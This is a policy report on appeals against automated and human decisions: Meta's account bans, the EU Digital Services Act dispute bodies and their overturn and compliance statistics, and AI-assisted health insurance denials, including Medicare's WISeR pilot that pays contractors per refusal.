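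The Board treated the case as a pilot, so its ruling offered principles rather than formal recommendations. It said platforms should let users give written reasons for an appeal, tell them what part automation played, and prioritize human review in borderline cases. The Board also warned that an appeal is not effective if it puts the decision through the same automated process again.

Meta welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld the ban. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta's promise to post initial responses to the Board's recommendations after reviewing them. Meta normally has 60 days to respond to recommendations, but that deadline did not apply here because the Board made no formal ones.

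The case was also a poor test of the commenters' complaints. Staff had examined the account before banning it, the ban was plainly justified, and the Board received no statement from the account holder. The Oversight Board's next ban case, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), announced on 2 December, has some of the same limits. It concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. A human reviewer assessed the picture, Meta referred the case, and the user never appealed, although the announcement labels the case a "user appeal". To examine the problem the commenters raised, the Board would need a case in which software banned someone and then rejected their appeal.

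### What Meta must change

Unlike the Board, the European Commission can fine a platform for breaking the DSA. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users could not explain why they were appealing or send evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). For example, someone accused of impersonation could not attach a document to prove that a page was hers.

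On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made changes offered by Meta legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Within four months, Facebook and Instagram must give EU users a text box in which to explain an appeal and let them attach up to three files. Meta must also make it easier to report illegal content, and the reporting option should take two clicks to reach instead of 11 to 20.

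This could make a difference for someone like Hanson. A second review of the same data will often produce the same answer, but business records or proof of a hacked account might change it if a person or system capable of judging that evidence does so. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, which has recorded more than 700 reports across Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. She also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

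The Commission has closed this part of its investigation, but it told Ströbele Romero that this does not mean it found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings. The announced changes affect what users can submit, but don't require Meta to correct a faulty rule or list when appeals expose one. With a text box, the Colombian user could have explained that the cartoon criticised police violence, and might have won. That would have been the 211th successful appeal, but the cartoon would have stayed in the bank.

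## Independent dispute bodies for platform decisions

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people in the EU take a dispute with an online platform to an outside body without going to court. The platform pays for the review but doesn't have to follow the ruling. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes one such dispute. In December 2025 a Czech photographer asked the Centre, a dispute body in Dublin, to review Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

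### From certification to ruling

An organisation that wants to hear disputes over platform decisions applies for certification to the regulator responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA) in its home country. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, it must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and have expertise in the disputes it takes. It can't tie its members' pay to the outcome of cases. A certificate lasts up to five years and is valid across the EU, and the regulator can revoke it. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies.

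A new body has to find its own start-up money. Appeals Centre Europe had a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Once it is running, a body can charge platforms for each case. User Rights, a Berlin company founded to do this work, finances itself that way, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. (Some ombudsmen charge financial firms similar case fees.)

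The user chooses a body that covers the platform, the subject and the language, and files the complaint online. Users can complain about a deleted post, a suspended account or a platform's refusal to remove something they reported. All eleven bodies currently handle complaints for free. The body first checks whether it can take the case. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, turns away disputes about copyright, impersonation and hacked accounts.

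The body then asks the platform for the disputed content, which takes platform staff time to provide. If nothing arrives within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may make a default decision in the user's favour. If the post is still online, it may instead review the post through the user's link. Its staff check the platform's decision against the platform's own policies, including any exceptions, and take human rights into account. Bodies have 90 days to rule, or 180 in complex cases, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech telecoms regulator, CTU. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average.

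The platform usually pays the body's fee, whoever wins. That fee must be reasonable and can't exceed the cost of the procedure. If the user wins, the platform also refunds any fee the user paid and the user's reasonable expenses. Under Article 21, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the body finds that the user manifestly acted in bad faith.

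After the ruling, the platform must still engage with the body in good faith. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, takes this to mean that the platform should consider carrying out the ruling and tell the body and the user whether it has done so. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe and was the Oversight Board's founding director. A user who gets no remedy this way can still sue.

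### The experiment behind the law

Article 21 grew out of research on a stricter arrangement, in which users paid a real fee and rulings were binding. The research started from the problem that a platform can face fines or lawsuits for leaving illegal material online but seldom faces consequences for removing lawful material. In a 2004 test, a researcher posted a public-domain text from 1871 with ten Dutch internet providers and sent them false copyright complaints. Seven removed or blocked the text. Users often challenge fewer than 1% of removals.

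Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, recreated this problem in a game with 148 students at Tilburg University. Each pair had a "provider", who stood for the platform, and a "creator", who stood for the person who made the post. The students were told nothing about posts or platforms. The provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" counted as taking the post down and "no" as leaving it up, and each was the right answer half the time. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze.

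Both players started each round with 10 tokens. When the provider took down a post, the creator lost 4 tokens, whether or not the takedown was right, and the provider lost nothing. Each time the provider wrongly left a post up, its risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. Taking the post down was therefore the safest choice for an unsure provider.

The creator could spend 2 tokens on a protest. Three times out of four the protest had no effect, which was meant to imitate platforms that ignore complaints. The rest of the time, the provider had to reconsider and would lose a token for refusing to change the answer.

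In one version of the game, a creator whose protest failed could pay 5 tokens to take the case to an outside body. The researchers programmed the body to be right every time, and the provider had to obey it. If the creator won, the provider paid 8 tokens, which covered the fee with 3 to spare, and the post came back. An earlier version of the study, *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process*, sets out what each player ended up with after a takedown, if the protest had no effect:

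| What the creator did | Provider's tokens | Creator's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the takedown | 10 | 6 |
| Protested, then gave up | 10 | 4 |
| Protested, complained to the body and won | 2 | 11 |
| Protested, complained to the body and lost | 10 | −1 |

The fee was meant to discourage weak complaints. Suppose the creator thinks the takedown was wrong with probability p and expects the provider to ignore the protest. Protesting and then complaining to the body has an expected value of 11p − (1 − p), or 12p − 1, while accepting the takedown is worth 6. Complaining is therefore worthwhile only if p is above 7/12, or about 58%, so a creator who has no idea who is right does better to accept the takedown. If protests and complaints were free, any chance of winning would justify complaining.

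All the students first played 15 rounds without the outside body. Then 72 of them played 15 more on the same terms, and 76 played with the body available. The later rounds came out as follows:

| | No outside body | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly taken down at first | 30% | 19% |
| Posts wrongly left up at first | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators protested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
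| Provider's average tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

With the body available, creators had 97 chances to complain to it. They complained 90 times and won 58 of those cases (64%). Their gains came largely at the providers' expense, and the two players' combined earnings did not change significantly.

The threat of a complaint to the dispute body made providers less eager to take posts down, but it did little to improve their overall accuracy. Their first decisions were right 63% of the time instead of 58%, a difference that could be chance. They improved clearly only on easy mazes, where they got 74% right instead of 61%. On hard mazes they got 55% right with the dispute body and 56% without it.

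Most of the improvement came from the body's rulings. After providers had a chance to reconsider, 64% of outcomes were correct, and the rulings raised that to 75%. Those 11 or so points, out of 17 gained in total, depended on a body that never erred and that providers had to obey. If providers could have ignored it, at most the other six points would have remained, and perhaps fewer, because the threat of a ruling would have been weaker.

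### What changed between the laboratory and the law

The Commission's 2020 draft of the DSA kept both the binding rulings and the fee rule. The final law dropped binding rulings because, according to Sullivan and colleagues, experts and policymakers feared they would privatise the courts. It also reduced the user's fee to a nominal amount that bodies don't have to charge.

| | Experiment | Law as passed | Practice in 2026 |
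|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | Half a round's starting tokens, refunded after a win | Nothing, or a nominal fee refunded after a win | Nothing |
| Platform pays | Only if it loses | Usually, win or lose | Win or lose |
| Platform must obey | Yes | No | No |

The nominal fee disappeared because the bodies compete for cases. Users choose where to take their case, so a body that charges them is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Suppose a body receives 100 euros from the platform for each case and adds a 5-euro user fee. Its income rises by 5% if every user stays, but falls if more than one in 21 users goes to a free rival.

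Appeals Centre Europe announced a 5-euro fee at its launch but never charged it. The Italian body mentioned a 10-euro fee on its website but dropped it in practice. The Hungarian body charged about 10 euros, set by its regulator, until new rules cut the fee to zero in March 2026. The official reason was to remove a barrier to access. Sullivan and colleagues suggest another reason, that two other bodies had begun accepting disputes in Hungarian.

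They argue that a fee structure meant to improve quality now rewards bodies for taking more cases, including weak ones. Users have no financial reason to hold weak cases back. The cap on fees limits what a body can gain from each case, but the body still has to cover rent and salaries. Free choice may also favour bodies with a reputation for siding with users. When the article was still a draft, Wimmers, a partner at an international law firm, warned that its incentives opened the way to "a race to the bottom".

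The platforms' incentives have changed less than this criticism implies. Suppose a platform draws 1,000 complaints a year at 100 euros each, and 400 are justified. It would pay 40,000 euros under the rule in the experiment, which charges it only for justified complaints, and 100,000 euros under current practice, which charges it for all of them. If it avoided 200 of the mistakes behind the justified complaints, and those users didn't complain, it would save 20,000 euros either way. Current practice adds 60,000 euros for unjustified complaints, which better decisions can't reduce. A platform can reduce that amount by making the dispute bodies harder to find, and Appeals Centre Europe says that all the platforms it covers need to do more to tell users about them. TikTok said it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but it did not answer when the bodies followed up that December.

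The critics have a financial interest of their own, because the technology companies they are linked to would pay less if fewer people complained. Sullivan and colleagues write from their experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which leading technology companies set up and which convenes platforms to discuss the dispute system. The partnership warned of abuse and rising costs in a paper described in MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). CCIA Europe, another industry association, also points out in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that platforms pay regardless of the outcome.

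Hughes describes Article 21 as a way to get an outside review without the time and expense of court. An argument for making that review free is that someone who has lost a single post may not risk even ten euros to get it back, however sure they are of winning. Fiala and Husovec designed their experiment to address a shortage of complaints. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't help people whose content is worth less than the cost of complaining, and suggest that charities could bring such cases cheaply or that a government could help pay for them.

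The experiment can't settle the argument because it compared paid outside complaints with no outside complaints and never tested free ones. Its 5-token fee was also larger than the 4 tokens the creator had lost, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a nominal charge. A small refundable deposit might discourage careless complaints while costing successful users nothing, but every dispute body would have to charge it, or competition would remove it again. A regulator could test the deposit's effect by waiving it for randomly chosen users and comparing how many in each group complain and how many win.

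### Two overturn rates from one set of rulings

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. When it reviewed the content, it ruled against the platform 1,714 times and in the platform's favor 1,193 times. It decided another 7,378 disputes in users' favor by default because the platform had not sent the content.

The Centre counts a decision as "overturned" when it disagrees with the platform, even if the platform then changes nothing. It overturned 1,714 of the 2,907 decisions it reviewed, or 59%. Including default decisions raises the rate to 9,092 out of 10,285, or 88%. The 59% is the better measure of how often the Centre found a mistake, because nobody looked for one in the default cases. An earlier headline figure, that the Centre had overturned more than three-quarters of decisions, combined reviewed and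 default decisions.

Nor does the 59% apply to the cases that went unreviewed. If the platforms were right in all of them, the Centre would have found mistakes in only 17% of the 10,285 decisions, and if they were wrong in all of them, in 88%. The mix of cases also differed greatly:

| What the platform did | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
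| Left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

(The figure of 5,000 is roughly what remains of the 7,378 after subtracting the other two.) Suspensions made up most of the default decisions but only about one in twenty of the reviewed cases. If each type of dispute had gone the same way in the unreviewed cases as in the reviewed ones, the Centre would have disagreed with the platforms about 47% of the time. Even this estimate is rough, because the platforms decided which content to send and may have been more willing to send it when they expected to win.

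Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, also helped push the rate up to 59%. They brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without their cases, the rate would have been about 54%.

User Rights' figures show a similar gap. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of proceedings concluded in 2025, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the legal merits. In cases where it expected platforms to supply the content they had restricted, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

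### Why the content doesn't arrive

Meta sent Appeals Centre Europe the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default decision is supposed to protect users when a platform withholds the content. In court, a defendant has a strong reason to respond to a claim, because ignoring it can mean losing and being made to pay. A platform that ignores a dispute body also loses, but it doesn't have to carry out the decision and can leave the account suspended. The Centre says frustrated users write to it about this every week. If the platform sends the content, it may get a reasoned ruling against it that the user can show to a judge. Withholding the content may therefore be safer for the platform.

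Platforms give other explanations. Some tell the Centre that they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. That may sometimes be true, since Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish. In 2025, YouTube objected that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, according to The Sun's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first content.

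The largest legal disagreement is over the word "behaviour". Article 21 lets users challenge a platform's decision that information they provided was illegal or broke its terms. Some platforms argue that when they suspend an account for the user's behaviour, there is no information to review and therefore no dispute under the article. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from ten of the dispute bodies, says this argument has excluded thousands of cases.

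The network accepts the argument in cases of phishing, malware or logins from a blocked device, where the platform may have acted without judging any post. But a user who loses an account after several strikes has usually lost it because of several posts, and impersonation generally involves a name, a picture and misleading content. The network quotes a standard refusal that cites policies on "account integrity and authenticity" without identifying a post, a rule or any evidence. Meta has no single policy by that name. A platform could be right about a particular account, but nobody outside the company can tell from such a reply.

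When a user disputes a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. But if the account had five strikes, the fifth post could be a clear violation and the first four could be mistakes. The ODS Network argues that users are entitled to a review of every post that earned a strike. That would make suspension cases slower and more expensive, but reviewing only the fifth post can't establish whether the user deserved the ban.

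### How often platforms comply

User Rights asks platforms what they did after its rulings and reports two measures. The first counts every case that ended as User Rights recommended, including cases in which it agreed with the platform and cases in which the platform gave way before any ruling, so it is not an implementation rate. It was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. The second counts only cases in which complainants got what they wanted. It was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta.

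An invented platform with 100 cases shows how the measures differ:

| How the case ended | Cases | Ended as recommended | User got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform gave way at the start | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Body agreed with the platform | 20 | Yes | No |
| Body ruled against it and it complied | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Body ruled against it and it refused | 10 | No | No |

The platform scores 90% on the first measure and 70% on the second. It carried out 30 of the 40 rulings against it, an implementation rate of 75%. The choice of measure matters much less for Meta. If both of its figures cover the same cases, Meta carried out at most about 7% of the rulings against it.

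Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate such a rate because platforms don't consistently tell it what they have done in response to its decisions. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' complaints and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In March 2026 another non-profit reported hundreds of racist posts on Instagram about a Champions League match, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several posts were still online.

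Hughes argues that even non-binding rulings matter, because together they reveal recurring failures. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, and lists carrying out these rulings as one way to do so. The Centre has given regulators its findings on the three groups' complaints to use in their work on those risks. Sharing the findings could eventually help people who never complained, but it does nothing for a person whose account is still suspended. The groups also chose which posts to report, so the 68% figure doesn't measure how much hate speech the platforms miss.

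Platforms can benefit from settling early. In 35.8% of the cases User Rights completed, the platform conceded before a ruling, after seeing the user's explanation. This happened in more than half of cases at one platform and about 2% at another. But an early settlement, like the goodwill payment to Maria, leaves no ruling that could help others.

### Proposals for repairing the system

On 13 November 2026 the European Commission published an outside study of how Article 21 works in practice, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. It concludes that the system is operational, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, compatible technical systems and cooperation in good faith. The study examines five problem areas: fees, the exchange of information, the implementation of rulings, which decisions users can dispute, and how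 platforms tell users about the dispute bodies. For each, it recommends measures for dispute bodies, platforms and regulators. It also recommends common best practices, structured cooperation and more transparency across the system. The study does not judge whether any platform has broken the law, and its findings are not the Commission's official position.

The ODS Network sent the study's researchers a detailed plan for how platforms should share information with dispute bodies. A standard list for each type of dispute would set out what the platform must send without being asked. For a reported comment, for example, the body should receive the comment, the video above it and the surrounding comments, because the person who reported it saw them together. The network expects such lists to be enough in at least 80% of cases. It also wants regulators to confirm that privacy law allows this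 sharing, and that a platform refusing to take part must give reasons and evidence specific to the case.

The industry group CCIA Europe asked for guidance on what dispute bodies may charge and for safeguards against abuse, while the ODS Network, which represents dispute bodies, wants its members to have stable funding. Publishing prices and costs would help with both, since regulators could then check that fees stay within the legal cap. Sullivan and colleagues call for an empirical study of the fee structure soon, and the random test of a deposit described above would be one way to do it.

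Eder and colleagues want all bodies to report implementation outcomes in the same way. Platforms must already publish the share of rulings they carry out, so regulators could compare the two sets of figures and ask about any gap. A common format should separate reviewed rulings from default decisions, because a platform has a better excuse for ignoring a decision if nobody considered the merits of the case.

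Better information alone would not restore many accounts. If platforms had sent the content in all of the roughly 5,000 suspension cases decided by default, and the Centre had again sided with users 35% of the time, about 1,750 people would have had a reasoned ruling in their favour. If platforms had implemented 7% of those rulings, about 120 people would have recovered their accounts, compared with about 1,300 at a 75% rate. Platforms may be more willing to follow a reasoned ruling than a default decision, so the number could be well above 120. Regulators could raise it further without making rulings binding, by treating a platform's refusal to comply as a failure to engage in good faith unless it gives specific reasons.

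## Clinician review of health coverage denials

American health insurers must follow an outside reviewer's ruling, whereas platforms can ignore one under the Digital Services Act. But few patients take a denial that far, so most depend on a clinician who works for the insurer or its contractor to catch a mistake. In a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, those contractors earn money only when they deny a request.

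### From the request to the outside reviewer

Under *prior authorization*, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets the insurer's approval first. Insurers use it to check that care is medically necessary and to save money.

Suppose Frank, who is 72, has broken his hip, and his doctor wants him to spend three weeks in a nursing facility. The hospital sends the insurer a request and part of his medical record. Software compares them with the coverage rules and may approve the stay within seconds. If it doesn't, a clinician at the insurer reviews the file and can approve, shorten or deny the stay. Frank can appeal to the insurer, which must give the case to a doctor who wasn't involved the first time. If that doctor also says no, an outside reviewer can order the insurer to pay. By then Frank may have gone home without the care, or paid for it himself.

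Medicare, the federal programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, comes in two forms. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a set amount for each member, so an insurer saves money when it refuses a treatment. An insurer that rejects a member's appeal must automatically send the case to an outside reviewer. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each treatment, and regional contractors process the claims. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, counts 1.7 prior authorization requests per member in Medicare Advantage that year, compared with about two per 100 people in traditional Medicare.

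### What the appeal figures show

The latest appeal figures that KFF gives for traditional Medicare are from 2022:

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Denied, at least in part | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Share of all denials that appeals reversed | 9.3% | 1.8% |

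Medicare Advantage patients won about 380,000 appeals, but nobody appealed 3.6 million other denials. The 80.7% overturn rate is not an error rate, since KFF notes that some requests approved on appeal may at first have lacked a document the insurer needed.

Denial rates can also mislead when insurers differ in how often they require approval. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both denied about 13 requests per 100 members. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, compared with 51% at Kaiser, where members appealed only 1.6% of denials.

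1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports a KFF finding that insurers denied 12–18% of standard requests in 2025, which is higher than the earlier 7.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer range covers three kinds of insurance and leaves out urgent requests.

The US health department's inspector general found that 95% of appealed denials for nursing-facility care like Frank's were reversed. This is good evidence that patients who are refused such care should appeal. It doesn't show that software caused the mistakes, since a rushed nurse with an incomplete file could make the same ones. KFF's data don't show the cause either, because they don't separate types of treatment.

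New York's external appeals, which researchers have studied for 2019 to 2025, come at a later stage, when a reviewer outside the insurance company decides. They can show where independent doctors disagree with insurers, but they exclude patients who gave up earlier or won their appeal inside the company. Insurers adopted more AI over those years. To test whether it caused any rise in reversals, researchers would need to know which denials software had prepared and compare them with similar denials that people had made without it.

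### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna

Two lawsuits concern the step before any appeal, when a clinician signs the denial. In November 2023, families of former UnitedHealth members sued the company over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off nursing-facility care against doctors' advice and disciplined employees who did not follow them. They also allege that about 0.2% of patients appeal and that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. If those numbers were right, appeals would correct only about two in every 1,000 denials.

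UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says that the program is a guide and that doctors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to argue breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide. The case may therefore depend on how much a doctor has to do for a decision to count as the doctor's own.

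Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over its refusal to pay for treatment they had already received. Cigna's PxDx program checks whether a test matches the patient's diagnosis and flags the claims where it doesn't. The patients allege that Cigna's doctors then signed denials in batches without opening the files. According to the complaint, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care.

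If the patients are right, doctors signed Cigna's denials with almost no review. It would then matter very little to the patients whether PxDx counts as AI.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have responded by reserving denials for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. An insurer's software must also use the patient's own medical history, not only data about a group. Since September 2025, Texas has banned the use of an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgement.

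These laws let software approve requests, which makes sense if the main worry is patients losing care. Their reach is limited because federal law largely shields Medicare Advantage plans and employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly from them. Separate federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to have a clinician with suitable expertise review denials made on medical grounds.

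Arizona's wording would forbid the batch signing alleged against Cigna. As with other human-review rules, though, a regulator could enforce it only with records of which files the doctor opened and for how long.

### Paying contractors from the savings

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot combines a clinician's check with an unusual way of paying the clinician's employer. It extends prior authorization in traditional Medicare to 13 services, including spinal injections for pain and implanted nerve stimulators, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste and assigned one technology company to each state.

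Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask the contractor for approval before treating the patient. The contractor normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. If the doctor treats the patient first, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Before refusing, the contractor must have a clinician confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage rules. The guide sets no minimum time for this check and doesn't specify whether the clinician should read the record before seeing the software's result.

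After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment. Frank, who was in Medicare Advantage, could instead appeal before he went to the nursing facility.

CMS pays the contractor for a refusal as follows:

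fee = average cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is what Medicare usually spends on the treatment in that area, including related items on the same day. The discount accounts for savings that would have happened anyway. It is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's regional contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. If the average cost is $2,000, the discount is 10% and the quality multiplier is 100%, the fee is $450.

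The contractor earns nothing for an approval but still has to pay for the review. If each review cost $40, a contractor earning $450 per refusal would need to keep its fee on about nine of every 100 requests to cover its costs. It would lose money in a state where nearly every request was sound.

The guide also allows contractors to refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient documents. Its payment rules don't exclude such refusals, provided the request contains the few details CMS needs to calculate the fee. A contractor could therefore earn $450 for refusing a request because the clinic left out a scan and didn't supply it later.

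### How often the contractor keeps its fee

A contractor loses its fee if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if Medicare pays for the treatment after a successful appeal. CMS takes back any fee it has already paid. If patients appealed 11.5% of refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals, as in Medicare Advantage, appeals would reverse about 9% of refusals and the contractor would keep its fee on about 91%.

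Traditional Medicare's 2022 figures are probably a closer guide, because WISeR uses the same appeal procedure. At those rates, the contractor would keep about 98% of its fees, and a clinician who confirmed a wrong refusal would seldom learn of the mistake through an appeal.

Resubmissions could change this sum much more than appeals. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine, AASM, reports a *Washington Post* analysis that campaigners cited in a lawsuit. In Texas, WISeR approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. If all the later approvals came from resubmissions within 120 days, doctors undid 22 of every 38 first refusals, or 58%. For 1,000 first refusals, the possibilities are:

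| Assumption | Undone by resubmission | Undone by appeal | Fees kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage appeal rates, no resubmissions | 0 | 93 | 907 |
| Traditional Medicare appeal rates, no resubmissions | 0 | 18 | 982 |
| Texas resubmissions, then Medicare Advantage appeal rates | 579 | 39 | 382 |
| Texas resubmissions, then traditional Medicare appeal rates | 579 | 8 | 413 |

The last two rows generously assume that the 22 requests in the Texas figures were refused before human review. "Human review" might instead mean the clinician's check before a refusal, in which case the requests were never refused and the contractor could not have lost a fee over them.

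Even when a contractor loses the fee, it is no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of further reviews. If it knows that a refusal is wrong but expects a 9% chance of a reversal, refusing earns it about $408 on average, while approving earns it nothing. To remove that gain, CMS would have to add a penalty of about $4,400 for each reversed refusal, nearly ten times the fee. Nobody has shown that a contractor reasons this way about individual patients, but the incentive could still affect how it sets up its software or how much time it gives its clinicians.

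### Quality scores and exemptions

CMS also adjusts fees each quarter for accuracy and timeliness. A contractor that earns at least 85% of the available quality points gets its full fees, one that earns 60–84% gets 95% of its fees, and one that earns less than 60% gets 90%. Even the lowest score would therefore reduce a $450 fee only to $405.

However, the reduction applies to every fee in the quarter, so it can be large. A contractor with 10,000 refusals at $450 each would lose $225,000 if its score fell from 85% to 84%, the same as losing 500 fees on appeal. Whether this discourages wrong refusals depends on how well the score detects them. A contractor with a score of 95% could also make a few more mistakes without losing anything.

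A contractor must exempt a doctor from review for at least a year if it approves at least 90% of the doctor's requests and there are at least ten of them. Contractors may make this threshold easier to meet but not harder. A clinic with 18 approvals out of 20 would qualify, but one more refusal would keep it under review. The contractor might still be glad to exempt the clinic, because reviewing 20 requests at $40 each costs $800 and two refusals bring in at most $900.

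### CMS's defence of the fee

CMS argues that the design discourages wrong refusals because, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn only one fee per patient for each treatment and must pay for every repeat review itself. This gives the contractor a good reason to approve a sound request from a doctor who will keep resubmitting it, since refusals would bring extra work and no fee, but the reason is weaker when the doctor's office is short of staff and likely to give up after the first refusal.

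CMS also promises to audit regularly whether refusals follow Medicare's rules, and it can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. Audits could be the best of these protections if CMS chose refusals at random, including uncontested ones, and published each contractor's results.

The case for the pilot is that unnecessary treatment wastes public money and can hurt patients, and that a contractor with a share of the savings has a reason to look for it. But Medicare has saved money without such a fee. According to KFF, an earlier prior authorization programme for non-emergency ambulance rides saved about $650 million over four years and met the conditions for nationwide expansion. Regional contractors reviewed those requests, and Medicare normally pays them for the cost of their work.

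### Who decides under WISeR

Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it began. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision of 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have done so.

The health department, which includes CMS, argued that its announcement was only guidance, that its pilots are voluntary, and that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. GAO replied that doctors in the six states have little choice, because the technology company will review their claims whether or not they ask for approval first.

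GAO found that the announcement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the technology companies. A regional contractor still issues the formal denial, but it has to follow the company's decision. The contractor is in a similar position to the clerk on Maria's helpline, except that patients appeal first to the contractor, which can then reach a different decision.

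GAO based its reasoning partly on the method of payment. Medicare already pays contractors called Recovery Auditors a share of the money they recover, but their reviews come after Medicare has paid the claims. Under WISeR, a refusal can stop the treatment. GAO considered only whether the change *could* affect the outcome of claims. It noted that licensed clinicians must make the final decision on refusals and wrote that the pilot's effects were still unclear.

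### What the 2026 records show

Most of what is publicly known about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) and more than 800 more in October.

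EFF found that two contractors together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which works in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved, a far higher share than the 22.9% that traditional Medicare refused in 2024 under its older prior authorization rules. Some of the gap could come from the choice of services, or from clinics still learning what to send. In a letter of 17 March, CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

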